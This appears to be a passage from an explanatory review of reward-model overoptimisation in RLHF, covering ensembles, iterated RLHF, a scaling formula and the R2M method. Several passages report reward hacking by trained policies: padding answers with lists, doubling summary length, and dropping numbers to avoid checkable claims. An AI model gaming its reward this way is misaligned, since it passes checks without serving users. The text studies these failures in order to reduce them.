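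The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they often gave their highest scores to different answers. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining had different top picks more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for a chat assistant. These differences grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

Scores from different models can also be offset from one another, because the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when a constant is added to every score for a prompt. One member might score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the others do. Its score would then never be the lowest, so the worst-case rule would never use it. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

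They then compared ensembles of five with different pretraining, ensembles of five with the same pretraining, and single reward models. With the largest reward models, best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries gave these win rates against the starting policy, as judged by a still larger reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% |
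| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90% |

During reinforcement learning, the judge's score often fell in the later stages when the reward came from a single model or from an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. It rarely fell when the members had been pretrained differently. But the judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. Evaluations by a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew.

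Some exploits worked against every kind of ensemble. In the chat comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against an ensemble with varied pretraining, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

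Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty well near the training data but not far from it, where all the members may make the same extrapolation error. If they do, the variance is small and even the lowest score is too high, as in the last row of the invented example.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain their conclusions. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used people's judgements. Eisenstein's team also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for every strength of KL penalty, giving each policy more time to find exploits. On their evidence, a developer with an ensemble still needs a penalty or a stopping point, and some measure of quality from outside the ensemble to set it. The more effective kind of ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for pretraining by the number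 of members, so Eisenstein's team released its 15 pretrained models for others to use.

### New comparisons in each round

New human judgements can reveal an error that every member of an ensemble makes. In *iterated RLHF*, a developer collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model, optimises the policy against it, and repeats. The Atari agents that kept receiving comparisons avoided lasting exploits in a similar way.

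Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds using a policy with 410 million weights and reward models with 70 million. The gold model was the AlpacaFarm reward model, which has 7 billion weights. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the reference policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

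The simplest use of the data, training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, gave higher gold reward than training on only the latest round or on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds. Averaging the successive reward models' scores or weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million weights, however, the mean and worst-case ensembles did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

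The choice of starting policy mattered too. Wolf and colleagues compared three options for the start of each round:

- **Restart from the reference policy.** This was the most reliable choice, because nothing the policy had learned from an earlier, worse reward model carried over.
- **Continue from the latest policy.** The policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.
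- **Start partway between the last round's starting and final weights.** This is the same operation as scaling down a finished update. Results improved steadily from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

With restarting, when a round stops matters less for the next one, because the developer discards the damaged policy. The developer still has to choose a checkpoint from the final round. With the other two options, damage from a round that ran too long carries over, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for those options.

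Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for each random seed, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours. Outside a simulation, the labels would be the larger expense. At AlpacaFarm's rate, 1,000 comparisons would cost about $300, only a little more than having people evaluate one model. A developer planning to pay people to test many checkpoints might do better to spend part of that money on another round. However, human labels are noisier than a gold model's, so a round might need more of them, and training has to wait while people label.

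### The predicted gain from more rounds

The gain of b · d · log k that Gao and colleagues predicted from splitting a run of length d into k equal rounds assumes that a and b stay constant and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b · log d + b · log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, the gold reward is 0.8 for one round, 3.6 for two, 5.2 for three and 6.3 for four. The second, third and fourth rounds add 2.8, 1.6 and 1.2, so the formula already predicts diminishing returns.

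But the formula never levels off, because every doubling of k adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, since the law must break down at short distances. Very short rounds would use only the start of the fitted curve, which is unrealistically steep.

The results from Wolf and colleagues fit the predicted slowdown but do not test the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last policy and covers only a fraction of the distance. In their experiment, the version that continued from the last policy did worst, and each of its rounds was as long as a full run. The most successful version restarted every round, so the distances did not accumulate. It also pooled a growing set of comparisons, which should lower b.

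Under the formula, each round still needs to stop in time, because the total gain is highest when every round ends at its own peak. In the example, that peak is about 20 nats from the round's starting point. Four such rounds would raise gold reward by 7.2, compared with 1.8 for one.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Retraining a whole reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, and collecting labels that often would be impractical. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates a small part of the reward model at each training step and uses no new human labels.

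An ordinary reward model takes only the text of a prompt and an answer as input. R2M adds the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes that text. A small added module extracts useful information from them and combines it with the reward model's representation of the answer. The added information has no weight at first and gains influence during training.

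At each step, the policy writes several answers to every prompt. After the policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as the winner. It then trains only the reward model's added module and scoring layer on these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss and a term that spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt.

The table shows results for a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion weights on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The right-hand column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. All the trained versions used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

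| Reward model | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Fixed | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled comparisons | 32.2% | 30.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |
| R2M with noise in place of the hidden states | 26.4% | 25.4% |

The hidden states helped, since replacing them with noise made the policy worse than one trained on a fixed reward model. The gain did not come from longer answers, because R2M's were about 8% shorter than those of the policy trained on the fixed reward model. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

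It is less clear that R2M repairs the errors that cause overoptimisation. Its new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores, so an exploit that scores highest in its group enters the training data as the preferred answer. In iterated RLHF, a person could mark that answer as the worse one. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs did rise, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, so it was not simply reinforcing its mistakes. But Wen and colleagues' results show that accuracy only roughly predicts a policy's quality.

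Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward model's average error. The bound is smaller with hidden states than without them, but this does not guarantee that the actual error is smaller. The part of the bound that grows as the policy's answers shift away from the starting ones is also the same with and without R2M.

Huang and colleagues say that R2M adds little computation because it reuses hidden states from the policy update and leaves most of the reward model unchanged. Despite a KL penalty in the training objective, the policy drifted further than it did with a fixed reward model. They read the higher win rates as a sign that this drift did no harm. However, they did not track an independent measure of quality over a longer run, so a developer using R2M would still have to check when quality peaks.
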